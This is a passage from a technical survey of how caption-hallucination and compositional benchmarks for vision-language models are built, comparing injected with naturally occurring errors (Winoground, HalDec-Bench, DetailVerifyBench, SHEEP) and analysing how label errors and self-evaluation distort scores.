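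*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* continues the practice of relying on a single text model. It checks wording only with GPT-2 because its test was too large for SugarCrepe's full procedure. The published effect sizes correspond to an AUROC of at most 55% for altered objects and attributes, and about 63% for altered relations. The paper concludes that the captions are hard to tell apart using the text alone.

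However, an AUROC can be near 50% even when scores differ slightly but consistently within each item, as LongCLIP's did on long descriptions. Comparing the captions within each item would be more informative.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking both captions from the same source. SugarCrepe compares human captions with ChatGPT's edits, so a model may be able to recognize the writer instead of the error. A single source would remove that clue, but the false caption can still be more probable than the true one. If an image shows people posing in a kitchen, the false caption "people are cooking in a kitchen" will be more probable than "people are posing in a kitchen", whoever writes them.

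They also recommend using more captions per image, but this doesn't help if all the altered captions have the same flaw. ARO's word-order items have four altered captions each, and text-only models still solve nearly all of them. On OHD-Caps, length alone could identify the accurate caption. If every insertion lengthened the text and each of the six deletions shortened it, the accurate caption would always be the seventh shortest. Adding several true captions of different lengths would work better, because length would no longer separate true captions from false ones.

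### Matching two images to two captions

A fixed preference for one caption doesn't help when each of two captions is correct for one of two images. *Winoground* (2022) introduced a test of this kind with 400 items. One item, reproduced in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), has the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", with a picture for each.

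Call the images i₀ and i₁ and their captions c₀ and c₁. The model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both images:

s(c₀, i₀) > s(c₁, i₀) and s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₀, i₁)

It earns the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both. (The names vary between papers, and *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) uses "text score" and "image score" the other way round.)

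A text-only method always gets zero because it ranks the two captions the same way for both images. A model also gets zero if its score is the sum of one term that depends only on the caption and another that depends only on the image. To earn any points, a model needs a score that depends on how well the caption and image match.

Chance is 25% for both the text score and the image score. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) shows that chance is one in six for the group score. A model passes on the group score only if it scores both matching pairs higher than both mismatched pairs, which is true of four of the 24 possible orders of the four scores.

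Delisle and Perona also show that a one-image test can hide a fixed preference. They tested CLIP on What's Up, a set of photographs of two objects whose captions differ in a preposition. CLIP picked "on" over "under" in 92.2% of the photographs where "on" was right, but picked "under" in only 22.3% of those where "under" was right. A test with only the first kind of photograph would make CLIP look excellent. CLIP chose the right caption for both photographs in a pair 14.6% of the time, and its group score was 3.9%.

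Newer models also look weaker under the strict scoring. SigLIP-2, a recent dual encoder, gets 84.3% on SugarCrepe, but its group score on Winoground is 15.2%, slightly below chance. VLMs that generate text can do better. Lin and colleagues got a group score of 24.8% using LLaVA-1.5's likelihoods, and 27.5% after correcting for the language prior.

A low Winoground score has other possible causes, though. Some items require common sense, understanding non-literal language, or recognizing details that are hard to see. The two images also come from separate searches of a photo library, so they can differ in ways unrelated to the captions, such as background or lighting. These differences can affect the similarity scores.

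Generated images can introduce a new clue. BiVLC extends caption tests by generating an image for each altered caption, and CLIP's group score on it is 47.2%. If a person wrote the accurate caption for a photograph, while a language model wrote the altered caption and an image generator made its image, a model could match captions to images by style. Two-way matching rules out success from a fixed preference for one caption or one image, but it doesn't rule out matching by style.

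Delisle and Perona's own test, CompoSET, keeps the images as similar as possible. In each of its 1,776 items, an image generator changed one detail of a scene, such as the colour of a tin, and left about 92% of the pixels unchanged on average. Both images are synthetic, so neither looks more artificial. All 22 dual encoders scored below the 16.7% expected from guessing, and the best got 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, was asked to choose between two options and got 42.5% on a sample of 200 items. Some models in that experiment favoured the first or second position, so Delisle and Perona ran each question in both orders.

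The type of edit made a large difference. When one object changed colour, the dual encoders' group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. When two objects exchanged colours, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less. Delisle and Perona conclude that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours to objects. But a strong preference for one caption, whatever the image, would also produce group scores near zero, as it does for "on" and "under". To separate the two explanations, one could add up the scores of the matching pairs and compare the total with that of the mismatched pairs:

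s(c₀, i₀) + s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₀, i₁) + s(c₁, i₀)

Each caption and each image appears once on each side of the comparison, so any fixed bias toward one of them cancels out. A model that tended to score the wrong assignment higher would fail more than half the time. However, a model could pass by scoring the right assignment only slightly higher and still have a group score near zero.

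## Injected errors compared with errors models make themselves

The altered captions in the tests so far contain injected errors. Even if an injected error can't be detected from the wording alone, it may be quite different from the errors VLMs make in their own captions. The most direct way to check is to run the same detector on both kinds of error and compare its scores.

### HalDec-Bench

HalDec-Bench supplies many errors that models made themselves. Saito and colleagues released a first version in November 2025 as AlignBench, with about 89,000 sentences from eight models. The March 2026 version has about 104,000. Ten VLMs wrote 93,180 of these as parts of longer captions for images from COCO and CC12M, a large web collection. For the other 11,157, five image generators made pictures from written descriptions, and a sentence is incorrect if the picture doesn't match it.

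To keep the images varied, Saito and colleagues sorted them into 50 groups by appearance and took 40 from each. They checked their annotators' work in batches of about 200 images, and personally reviewed every sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators had marked incorrect. In a final inspection of 539 sentences, they found that 97% of the labels were correct. About 16% of the sentences in the dataset are incorrect.

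In the March 2026 results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average AUROC over eight captioners, at 79.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 77.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2% on its own captions and averaged 83.5% on those of the other seven captioners.

A BLIP model had an average AUROC of 52.6%, and TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on altered captions, averaged 52.0%. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing, although BLIP's matching score ranks more than 80% of SugarCrepe's pairs correctly. Part of that gap arises because AUROC also compares sentences about different images.

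### The same detector on different errors

Saito and colleagues also ran some of their detectors on older datasets. The table shows the March 2026 results for GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Words per sentence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | A rule that replaces one noun | 11.8 | 94.6% |
| SugarCrepe | Edits by a language model | 11.1 | 92.4% |
| M-HalDetect | Text by one VLM | 18.0 | 85.4% |
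| HAT | Captions by four older models | 13.6 | 84.6% |
| HalDec-Bench | Captions by ShareGPT | 18.3 | 81.5% |
| HalDec-Bench | Captions by GPT-4o | 14.7 | 69.7% |
| HalDec-Bench | Captions by Gemini 3 Pro | 17.4 | 55.1% |

If we pick one correct and one incorrect sentence at random, GPT-5-mini scores the incorrect one higher about 5% of the time on FOIL, where the errors are injected, and about 30% of the time on GPT-4o's captions, where the errors are the model's own. The injected errors are clearly easier for GPT-5-mini to detect, but the datasets also differ in several other ways, some of which matter more than whether a person or program injected the error.

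GPT-5-mini scores lower on GPT-4o's captions than on SugarCrepe, and most of the drop seems to come from the captioner's strength rather than the switch from injected to natural errors. The best evidence is M-HalDetect, which Gunjal, Yin and Bas published in 2024 with about 16,000 detailed annotations of text by a single VLM. Saito and colleagues modelled their own labels on it. Its errors are natural, yet GPT-5-mini scores only 7 points lower on it than on SugarCrepe. The score falls another 16 points between M-HalDetect and GPT-4o's captions, although both have natural errors. HAT, which also has natural errors from older captioners, gives nearly the same score as M-HalDetect.

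Sentence length explains little of it. GPT-4o's errors are harder to detect, even though its sentences are shorter than ShareGPT's. The images may explain more, because CC12M includes many illustrations and pictures with text, and most captioners make more mistakes on these.

Natural errors also tend to be subtler than FOIL's wrong objects. In the VLM Qwen2's caption for a photograph of a pizza, the annotators marked only "partially", in a phrase about a removed slice, and "holding", in a phrase about a person with a glass of wine. Attribute errors like these are the most common type for many of the captioners.

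FOIL and SugarCrepe also pair every false caption with an accurate one that covers the same subjects in almost the same words. In HalDec-Bench, the incorrect sentences describe different things from the correct ones, so a detector that rates some subjects higher than others will lose more AUROC there.

Wrong labels could also lower the scores, especially for captioners that make few errors. If 3% of all labels are wrong and most of those are on sentences marked incorrect, a perfect detector would score well below 100%. But Gemini 3 Pro reaches 80.7% on GPT-4o's captions, so wrong labels can't be the main reason for GPT-5-mini's 69.7%.

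### Errors that detectors tend to miss

The high ratings that GPT-4o and Llama 4 give to early sentences are partly justified, since the first sentence of a caption contains fewer errors than the second to fourth, where errors are most frequent. A detector that rates opening sentences highly will often be right, but it will miss more of the errors that do occur there. FOIL and SugarCrepe can't measure this effect because their captions aren't parts of longer texts.

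Rating each sentence alone might also deny the detector useful context, such as which cat "the cat" refers to. Saito and colleagues tested this by including the preceding sentences. GPT-5-mini's AUROC rose from 81.5% to 82.6% on ShareGPT's captions but fell from 81.1% to 79.5% on captions from another VLM, CogVLM, so missing context explains little.

How the model is asked for a rating matters more. When the 109-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 explained its reasons before giving a rating, its AUROC on GPT-4o's captions rose from 67.5% to 71.1%. Averaging ten such ratings raised it to 75.0%. The AUROC from a single quick rating can therefore understate what a model can detect.

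Detectors penalized incorrect sentences least when the error was about number or direction, such as which way a person is facing. FOIL contains neither type of error, so a high score on it doesn't show that a detector can catch them.

Locating the error within a sentence is harder. Saito and colleagues told four detectors that a sentence contained a mistake and asked them to mark it. A mark counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the annotators' mark. The best detector, the largest Llama 4, averaged 24.2%. So a detector can recognize that a sentence is suspicious without identifying what is wrong with it.

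### DetailVerifyBench

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison by using the same images and captions for both injected and natural errors. Its 1,000 images are divided equally between software screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Gemini 3 Pro described each image in about 200 words. Annotators then corrected the false details, changing the sentence structure and vocabulary as little as possible. A program compared the two texts to find which words had been wrong.

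One set of captions contains natural errors, and each caption has a corrected version. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, then wrote new errors into the corrected captions. The detectors had to copy each caption and put tags around any false words, without knowing how many there were.

Wang and colleagues score the tags by token. Precision is the share of tagged tokens that are really false, and recall is the share of false tokens that the detector tagged. F1 combines them:

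F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Removing errors that the text gives away

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to filter out injected errors that contradict the rest of the caption or are implausible in themselves. After Gemini 3 Flash edited a caption, GPT-5.2 read it without the image or the tags and looked for mistakes. The researchers deleted the errors it found and sent its reasons to Gemini 3 Flash for the next round of editing.

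To measure the effect, they gave two detectors the captions from each round, this time with the images.

| Rounds of filtering | GPT-5.2, recall | GPT-5.2, F1 | Qwen3-VL-8B, recall | Qwen3-VL-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The third round made almost no difference, so the final dataset uses two rounds. A filter based on one text model can leave clues that another model can use, as happened with SugarCrepe. Here, though, Qwen3-VL-8B's recall fell about as much as GPT-5.2's, which suggests the filter removed clues that both models could use.

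The results are also evidence of grounding. GPT-5.2 failed to spot most of the remaining errors from the text alone, but with the image it found 53% of the false tokens. It might have found some of those by rereading the text under different instructions, but the image probably accounts for most of them.

### The gap between injected and natural errors

Even after this filtering, the injected errors were far easier to find than the natural ones. The table shows results from April 2026 for seven of the models.

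| Detector | F1, injected | F1, natural | Recall, injected | Recall, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

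One possible reason is the density of errors. Gemini 3 Pro's captions contain 1,724 errors in about 202,000 words, or one for every 117 words. Where errors are rare, false alarms lower precision more. Suppose a detector finds half of the false words in a 200-word caption and also tags two correct words. If the caption has 20 false words, the detector's precision is 10/12 and its F1 is 0.63. If the caption has only two, precision falls to 1/3 and F1 to 0.40, though the detector is no worse at recognizing errors.

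Recall, however, is 50% in both cases, because it doesn't depend on false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro's recall falls from 0.66 on injected errors to 0.10 on natural ones, so density isn't the main cause of the gap.

This fall may look larger than it is because some captions contain no errors. About 37% of Gemini 3 Pro's captions needed no correction, and recall is undefined for them. If they count as zero in the average, even a perfect detector would score only 0.63. Several models have lower recall overall than on almost every type of error, which is consistent with this explanation. If these captions were counted as zero, Gemini 3 Pro's recall on the captions that contain errors would be about 0.16, still only a quarter of its recall on injected errors.

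Gemini 3 Pro is also checking its own captions. If it misread a sign when writing the caption, it may misread it the same way when looking for errors. This could explain why it has a higher F1 than the largest Qwen3.5 on injected errors but a lower one on natural errors. But Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.4 didn't write the captions, and their scores drop by similar proportions from injected to natural errors, so self-checking can explain only a small part of the drop.

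The mix of error types differs as well. The natural set has one error about camera position or angle, compared with 92 in the injected set, and eight about the overall scene, compared with 86. Spatial errors are the most common natural errors in film frames and posters, and most models find them hard to detect. But recall is lower on natural errors even within each type. Gemini 3 Pro's recall is 0.63 on injected spatial errors and 0.09 on natural ones. For colour errors it is 0.72 and 0.10, and for misread text 0.88 and 0.40.

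Wang and colleagues suggest that injected errors are easier to detect because they are local changes to an otherwise clean text, whereas natural errors are tied to how the model generated the caption. Which details are wrong may matter even more. A strong captioner makes mistakes on details that are hard to see, such as small or partly hidden ones, and other VLMs are likely to have trouble with the same details. An editor can change any detail, including the colour of a large car in the foreground, which almost no VLM would get wrong by itself.

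An error can be harder to detect when it mentions something that would normally be there. When describing a screenshot from a Mac, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the Safari icon in the row of applications, where it usually appears. The icon wasn't there, and most of the detectors missed the mistake.

### Errors that people write on purpose

People can also write the errors. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, wanted a test that would not go out of date whenever a new VLM appeared. Their dataset, SHEEP, covers Chinese, English, French and Italian. It has 18,400 answers by five VLMs to questions about images, and 1,600 answers by people who deliberately included a mistake. People wrote 400 of the human answers, and the rest are corrected machine translations of those 400.

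The writers wrote each answer from scratch instead of altering an accurate caption, as FOIL and SugarCrepe do. They chose one type of error for each answer: inventing something, describing something wrongly, misreading text, miscounting, or another mistake. Three annotators then marked the errors in each answer without relying on the writer's label.

The deliberate errors were again easier to identify. Mickus and colleagues asked Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, to choose the type of error in each answer or say that there was none. It classified about 66% of the human-written answers correctly, compared with 46% to 57% of the VLM-written answers, depending on the VLM. Annotators also agreed with each other more about the human-written answers, so clearer labels may explain part of Gemma 3's higher accuracy on them.

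*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used SHEEP as its test data. By the end of July 2026, 27 teams had submitted systems that estimate the probability that each character of an answer belongs to an error. Three scores decide the rankings. One measures how much a system's marks overlap with the annotators', and another is a correlation that takes the type of error into account. The simplest is the correlation between the system's estimates and the share of annotators who marked each character. If an answer has no marked errors, a system gets 1 for marking nothing and 0 otherwise.

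This rule makes the raw scores hard to compare. A system that never marks anything gets 0.30 on a random sample of English VLM answers, because about 30% of them have no marked errors. The same system gets 0.01 on the English human-written answers, because nearly all of them contain a marked error.

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines five VLMs and keeps the characters that at least two of them mark. It came first in French, Italian and Chinese on both correlation scores. On the simplest score, it got 0.68 for the English human-written answers and 0.44 for the random English VLM answers. These averages include answers without errors. If the system got all of those right, its average on the VLM answers with errors would be 0.20, and if it got none of them right, 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.68 to 0.69 for the human-written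 answers with errors, so the natural errors were harder for this system in either case.

The English winner, by the team TÜRKSAT, scored 0.28 to 0.70 on natural errors and 0.64 to 0.65 on deliberate ones. Because these ranges overlap, its results don't show whether natural errors were harder to locate.

Disagreement between annotators limits all these scores. Ehsan and colleagues found that 80% to 86% of the characters marked as false in the training data, which contains only VLM answers, were marked by just one of the three annotators. Some annotators marked only the wrong word, while others also marked accurate details about the same object. A correct but hard-to-verify guess at where a photograph was taken could also count as an error.

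The wording of the deliberate errors also provides some clues. Team USP's system used only text when marking the answers, and its training data had no human-written answers. It still got 0.37 on the simplest score for the English ones, more than half the score of Ehsan and colleagues' system. Having people write deliberate errors therefore doesn't guarantee avoiding the problem that text-only baselines reveal in edited captions.

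### Whether detectors keep their order

A test that overstates how many errors detectors find could still rank them correctly. In DetailVerifyBench, detectors rank similarly on injected errors and on errors models make themselves. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, is 0.86 for F1 and 0.95 for recall.

Much of that agreement comes from the wide range of models, some of which score close to zero on both sets. Among the seven with the highest F1 on natural errors, the correlation calculated from the rounded scores is only about 0.37. Seven models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the injected errors are less useful for choosing among the best detectors than for separating good ones from poor ones.

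A model's rank can also differ between injected and natural errors. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks in the middle on natural errors but second from the bottom on injected ones, because it found hardly more of the injected errors than of the natural ones. In Saito and colleagues' results, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranks second of four detectors on FOIL, with 91.8%, but last on GPT-4o's captions, with 61.1%. GPT-5-mini ranks first on both.

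The human-written errors in SHEEP give similar results. Mickus and colleagues tested ten VLMs as detectors in four languages, which gave 40 scores on the human-written answers. They compared these with the detectors' scores on answers written by each of the five VLMs. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, at least as high as the correlations between scores on answers from most pairs of VLMs. Some of the agreement may come from differences between languages or from the large differences in size between the detectors.

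In SHROOM-Visions, team rankings on human-written answers correlated with rankings on random VLM answers at 0.80 to 0.87, depending on the language. When the systems also had to name the type of error, the correlation fell to 0.68 in English and 0.58 in Chinese.

The ranking of systems can be uncertain even within one test. When Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test items, the system that had won in English ranked anywhere from first to tenth. Small differences in score are therefore little evidence that one system is better than another, whether the errors are injected or made by models themselves.

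These results support using injected errors to rank detectors roughly, but not using the share of injected errors a detector finds as an estimate of the share of real errors it would catch. In DetailVerifyBench, that estimate would be more than four times too high for most models in the table.

### From detection to paired ranking

In HalDec-Bench, the detector rates single sentences, and in DetailVerifyBench and SHROOM-Visions it has to mark the exact words that are wrong, so none of these experiments tests paired ranking. A model can do badly at either task and still rank two versions of a caption correctly, because it only needs to give the accurate one a slightly higher score, without setting a cut-off or locating the error.

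In an early experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, an accurate and an altered caption for each of 100 images (*GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*). They made the altered captions by hand, mostly by changing a category, colour, place, number or position. GPT-4V's choice agreed with people's 95% of the time when it saw both captions together, and 86% of the time when it rated each caption separately and the higher rating decided.

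Zhang and colleagues explain that comparing two captions directly is easier than keeping a consistent standard across separate ratings. They also found that GPT-4V's ratings varied more than people's, which they attribute to randomness in how it generates text. GPT-4V might rate the same caption 80, 82 or 85 on different attempts, which could reverse the order of two captions of similar quality. Ranking captions by separate ratings can therefore understate how well a model can distinguish them when it compares them directly.

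For these reasons, Gemini 3 Pro's F1 of 0.10 on natural errors doesn't mean that it would rank an accurate caption first only 10% of the time. Natural errors are still difficult in a paired test, however. If a detail is too small for the model to read, seeing two captions doesn't make it clearer, so the model has to guess or rely on the language prior, which will often favour the false version if the error is a typical one. Ranking accuracy is therefore likely to be lower on natural errors than on injected ones, but the difference may not match the gap in F1.

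DetailVerifyBench already has the material to compare injected errors with errors models make themselves. In about 630 of its items, the annotators corrected at least one mistake in Gemini 3 Pro's caption. The corrected text could serve as the reference caption and the original as the false one, and the two would have nearly the same length and wording. A second set of pairs could compare the same corrected text with the version containing injected errors. Captions with only one natural error would be the most informative, because a wrong ranking could then be traced to a single detail.

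## How errors by caption generators distort the results

In a ranking test, a model gets a point for scoring the reference caption above the altered one, on the assumption that the reference is more accurate. That assumption may be wrong if a VLM wrote the reference, because that VLM may have hallucinated too. The edit can also fail by producing an altered caption that is still true. These two problems affect the test differently, and many errors in a reference don't change which caption should rank higher.

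### How an error changes the label

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a blue sofa, with a lamp nearby. The generated reference caption wrongly describes the sofa as green in the first three rows of this example and is accurate in the last two.

| What happens | Reference caption | Altered caption | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both captions share an old error | A brown dog sleeps on a green sofa. | A white dog sleeps on a green sofa. | Holds |
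| The replacement corrects an error | A brown dog sleeps on a green sofa. | A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa. | Reverses |
| The deletion removes an error | A brown dog sleeps on a green sofa. | A brown dog sleeps on a sofa. | Reverses |
| The replacement is also true | A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa. | A brown dog rests on a blue sofa. | Void |
| The inserted object is present but unannotated | A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa. | A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa near a lamp. | Void |

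When the altered caption keeps an error made by the caption generator, the reference has one mistake and the altered caption has two, so the reference should still score higher. But a detector that rates whether a caption is free of mistakes could correctly give both captions 0, and the tie would count as a failure. The error can also distort AUROC, which treats the false reference as correct and compares it with captions of other images.

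A replacement is most likely to correct an error when a detail has only two possible values. *AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025), the first version of HalDec-Bench, shows a caption in which LLaVA wrote that a bear's eyes are closed when they are open. An editor who changed "closed" to "open" to make the caption false would make it true. With colours, the editor is more likely to replace one wrong value with another. Changing the green sofa to a red one leaves one error in each caption, so the label is invalid.

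Deleting a false detail from a caption makes the label wrong, because the altered caption is then more accurate than the original. In another AlignBench example, the captioning model ShareGPT described a person holding a towel that isn't in the picture. A model that correctly ranks the caption without the towel higher is marked wrong.

If the replaced or inserted detail is true of the image, both captions are true, and ranking either one higher is not evidence of hallucination. The caption that mentions the lamp is also more complete, so a test meant to reward true detail would be marking the wrong caption as correct.

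This risk grows with the number of altered captions, because a single inserted object that is really in the image can decide the result for the whole item. If each of the nine objects that OHD-Caps inserts per image had an independent 2% chance of being present but missed by the segmentation model, about 17% of items would include at least one such object (1 − 0.98⁹).

### How often captioners are wrong

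AlignBench's annotators found errors in 26.6% of ShareGPT's sentences and 8.2% of GPT-4o's. The share of captions with an error is higher, because a caption has several sentences. If each sentence is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a caption of n sentences is free of errors with probability pⁿ. At 8.8 sentences per caption, about 7% of ShareGPT's captions would be free of errors (0.734^8.8). At 6.4 sentences per caption, about 58% of GPT-4o's would be (0.918^6.4).

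The table applies the same calculation to all ten captioners in the March 2026 version.

| Captioner | Wrong sentences | Sentences per caption | Captions without errors, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 8.8 | 7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 6.9 | 23% |
| Llama 4, 109 billion parameters | 14.8% | 7.4 | 31% |
| Qwen2 | 11.2% | 7.9 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% | 4.7 | 61% |
| CogVLM | 8.5% | 3.7 | 72% |
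| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 6.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.8% | 5.2 | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 5.0 | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 74% |

The table uses 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, from the detailed statistics in the appendix to Saito and colleagues' paper, although the paper's main text gives 6.5% for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Newer models have since outperformed all ten, so current captioners may make fewer errors.

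How likely a caption is to contain an error depends on its length as well as the generator's accuracy. CogVLM gets slightly more of its sentences wrong than GPT-4o does, but its captions are shorter, so more of them should be free of errors.

The last column probably underestimates the share of captions without errors. Some images are harder than others, so errors tend to fall in the same captions, which leaves more captions with none. Variation in caption length has the same effect, because shortening a caption raises its chance of having no errors by more than lengthening it by the same amount lowers that chance.

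Data from Wang and colleagues on Gemini 3 Pro's captions in DetailVerifyBench show this clustering. The last column of this table, which is not from their paper, shows the share of captions that would contain an error if the same number of errors were spread randomly across the captions. This share equals 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number of errors per caption.

| Image type | Words per caption | Errors per caption | Captions with errors | Expected if errors fell at random |
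|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs | 148 | 0.3 | 26% | 29% |
| Charts | 197 | 1.0 | 41% | 62% |
| Software screenshots | 196 | 1.4 | 68% | 75% |
| Film frames | 214 | 3.1 | 88% | 95% |
| Posters | 257 | 2.9 | 90% | 94% |

For every image type, fewer captions contain errors than the random calculation predicts, and the difference is largest for charts. The same captioner produces an error-free caption for 74% of nature photographs but only 10% of posters, so an error rate measured on ordinary photographs can't be used for a test built on posters or film frames.

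Text that already accompanies an image online isn't necessarily more reliable than model-written captions. In an early draft of *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to check the objects mentioned in 1,000 captions from each of three sources. It marked as absent 17.0% of the objects in LLaVA-1.6's captions, 19.7% of those in ShareGPT's, and 18.8% of those in the original web text. The web captions contained fewer false objects in total because they named only about two objects each, while the model-written ones named six or seven. GPT-4o's own mistakes also affect these rates.

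A similar problem arises when a test generates images from captions, as BiVLC does for its altered captions, because the image may not match the caption. In HalDec-Bench, 65.9% of the sentences given to Stable Diffusion 3.5 incorrectly described the image it produced. The rate was 20.3% for GPT-Image-1 and 9.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Image. These prompts specified positions and which way animals or people were looking, so simpler captions would probably produce fewer mismatches.

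### What wrong labels do to ranking accuracy

Suppose a share e of the labels in a two-way test is reversed, and a model picks the truly better caption with probability a on every item. It gets a point when it is right about an item with a correct label, or wrong about an item with a reversed one:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of the labels are reversed, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.5%, which nearly doubles its apparent error rate. Even a perfect model scores only 95%, so differences between scores above that level can't be trusted.

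Wrong labels lower measured accuracy less for weaker models. A model that guesses at random still scores 50%, and one that does worse than chance scores higher than it should. For example, a true accuracy of 34% is measured as 35.6%.

If e is known, the formula can be turned around to estimate the true accuracy:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

An observed accuracy of 90% implies a true accuracy of 91.7% if 2% of the labels are reversed, and 94.4% if 5% are. So if a small audit estimates the share of reversed labels only to within a few points, the corrected score is uncertain by about as much.

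Void labels do less damage on average. If 5% of the items have two equally accurate captions and the model chooses between them at random, an accuracy of 95% falls to 92.75%. But the model might always prefer the reference because it is shorter or more natural, which would give 95.25%, or always prefer the altered caption, which would give 90.25%.

The share of captions with errors overestimates e, because an edit to one detail leaves most errors in both versions, where they don't change the order. By the calculation above, about 42% of GPT-4o's captions contain an error, but only 8.2% of its sentences are wrong. If the edit is made in a randomly chosen sentence, e is at most 8.2%, and it reaches that limit only if every edit to a wrong sentence corrects or deletes the error. At the limit, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 87.6%. With ShareGPT's captions, the limit is 26.6%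 and the same model would score 71.1%.

Edits aren't always random. Wang and colleagues used a model to inject errors and told it to look for words that are easy to get wrong. Caption generators are likely to get the same details wrong, so in an uncorrected caption this method would alter existing errors more often than random edits would. This does little harm in DetailVerifyBench because people corrected the captions before the model injected errors.

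### Spelling errors that affect one type of model

Reversed labels that affect all models equally lower the scores of good models but don't change how the models rank. If e is the share of reversed labels and a is a model's true accuracy, its measured accuracy is e + a(1 − 2e), which rises with a as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. When e is 5%, a 10-point difference between two models shrinks to 9 points. The ranking can change when the errors favour one model over another.

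Spelling mistakes in SugarCrepe's human-written reference captions can distort the results. Tschannen and colleagues report that CapPa, one of their captioning models, lost on Add items only because of typos such as "toliet" for "toilet" and "bridge" for "bride". They show corrected scores for one item of each kind.

In the toilet item, the misspelling outweighed the false detail. "Bridge," unlike that misspelling, is a real word. A caption about a bridge and groom cutting a wedding cake is literally false, so a low score for it is partly justified.

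The published percentages correspond to about 26 losses in 2,754 items for the larger CapPa model, 28 for its smaller version, and 34 for another small model trained only to predict captions word by word. If typos in the dataset caused all of these losses, the differences between the models are not evidence about hallucination.

The same typo lowered CLIP's score only slightly. With scores multiplied by 100, CLIP gave the misspelled toilet caption 20.4 and the false caption 19.1, so it got the item right. Correcting the spelling raised the accurate caption's score only to 21.3. The typo therefore counts against the captioning model but not against CLIP, a dual encoder, even though both models prefer the accurate caption once the spelling is fixed.

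### Models that judge their own captions

A model can also benefit from errors in references it wrote. Suppose model A wrote the references for a test, and in 5% of the items, the edit meant to add an error instead corrected one of A's mistakes, which reversed the label. On the other 95%, A picks the better caption 92% of the time and model B does so 94% of the time. On the reversed items, A repeats its mistake and always prefers its own false caption, which counts as correct, while B still picks the better caption 94% of the time and is marked wrong each time it does. A therefore scores 92.4% and B 89.6%, although B is more accurate on both sets of items.

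The test gives A 92.4% and B 89.6%. With correct labels, A would have scored 87.4% and B 94.0%. A appears better because the test counts its repeated mistakes as correct answers.

HalDec-Bench provides evidence that models tend to miss their own errors. This table shows the AUROC of the two best detectors on captions by different models. The first row averages over the six captioners other than these two models.

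| Captions written by | Gemini 3 Pro as detector | GPT-5 as detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six other models | 84.8% | 82.2% | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.2% | 60.4% | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 69.8% | +6.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro does slightly better than GPT-5 on captions that neither model wrote. Its lead is larger on GPT-5's captions, but it falls behind on its own. Each model therefore does relatively worse on its own text. Comparing detectors matters here because Gemini 3 Pro's errors are hard for every model to detect. No detector in the study exceeds 62.2% on them, so Gemini 3 Pro's low score on its own captions isn't all self-preference.

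The same pattern appears with the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 and GPT-4o. Llama 4 leads by an average of 6 points on captions by ShareGPT, LLaVA, Qwen2 and CogVLM, and by almost 10 on GPT-4o's captions, but it trails by 4 on its own captions. To test the effect further, Saito and colleagues had captions by Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 annotated for 500 images each. Both models also did much worse on their own captions.

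To produce these results, a detector must raise the scores of its own incorrect sentences more than those of its correct ones. A uniform preference for familiar style would not explain the results, because each AUROC covers only one captioner's sentences and would stay the same if the detector added five points to every sentence's score. The incorrect sentences could gain more if the detector misreads the image the same way when captioning and when scoring, or if its correct sentences already score near the top of the scale and have little room to rise. GPT-4o's ratings fit both explanations. It rates its own incorrect sentences higher than Llama 4's, and only slightly lower than its own correct ones.

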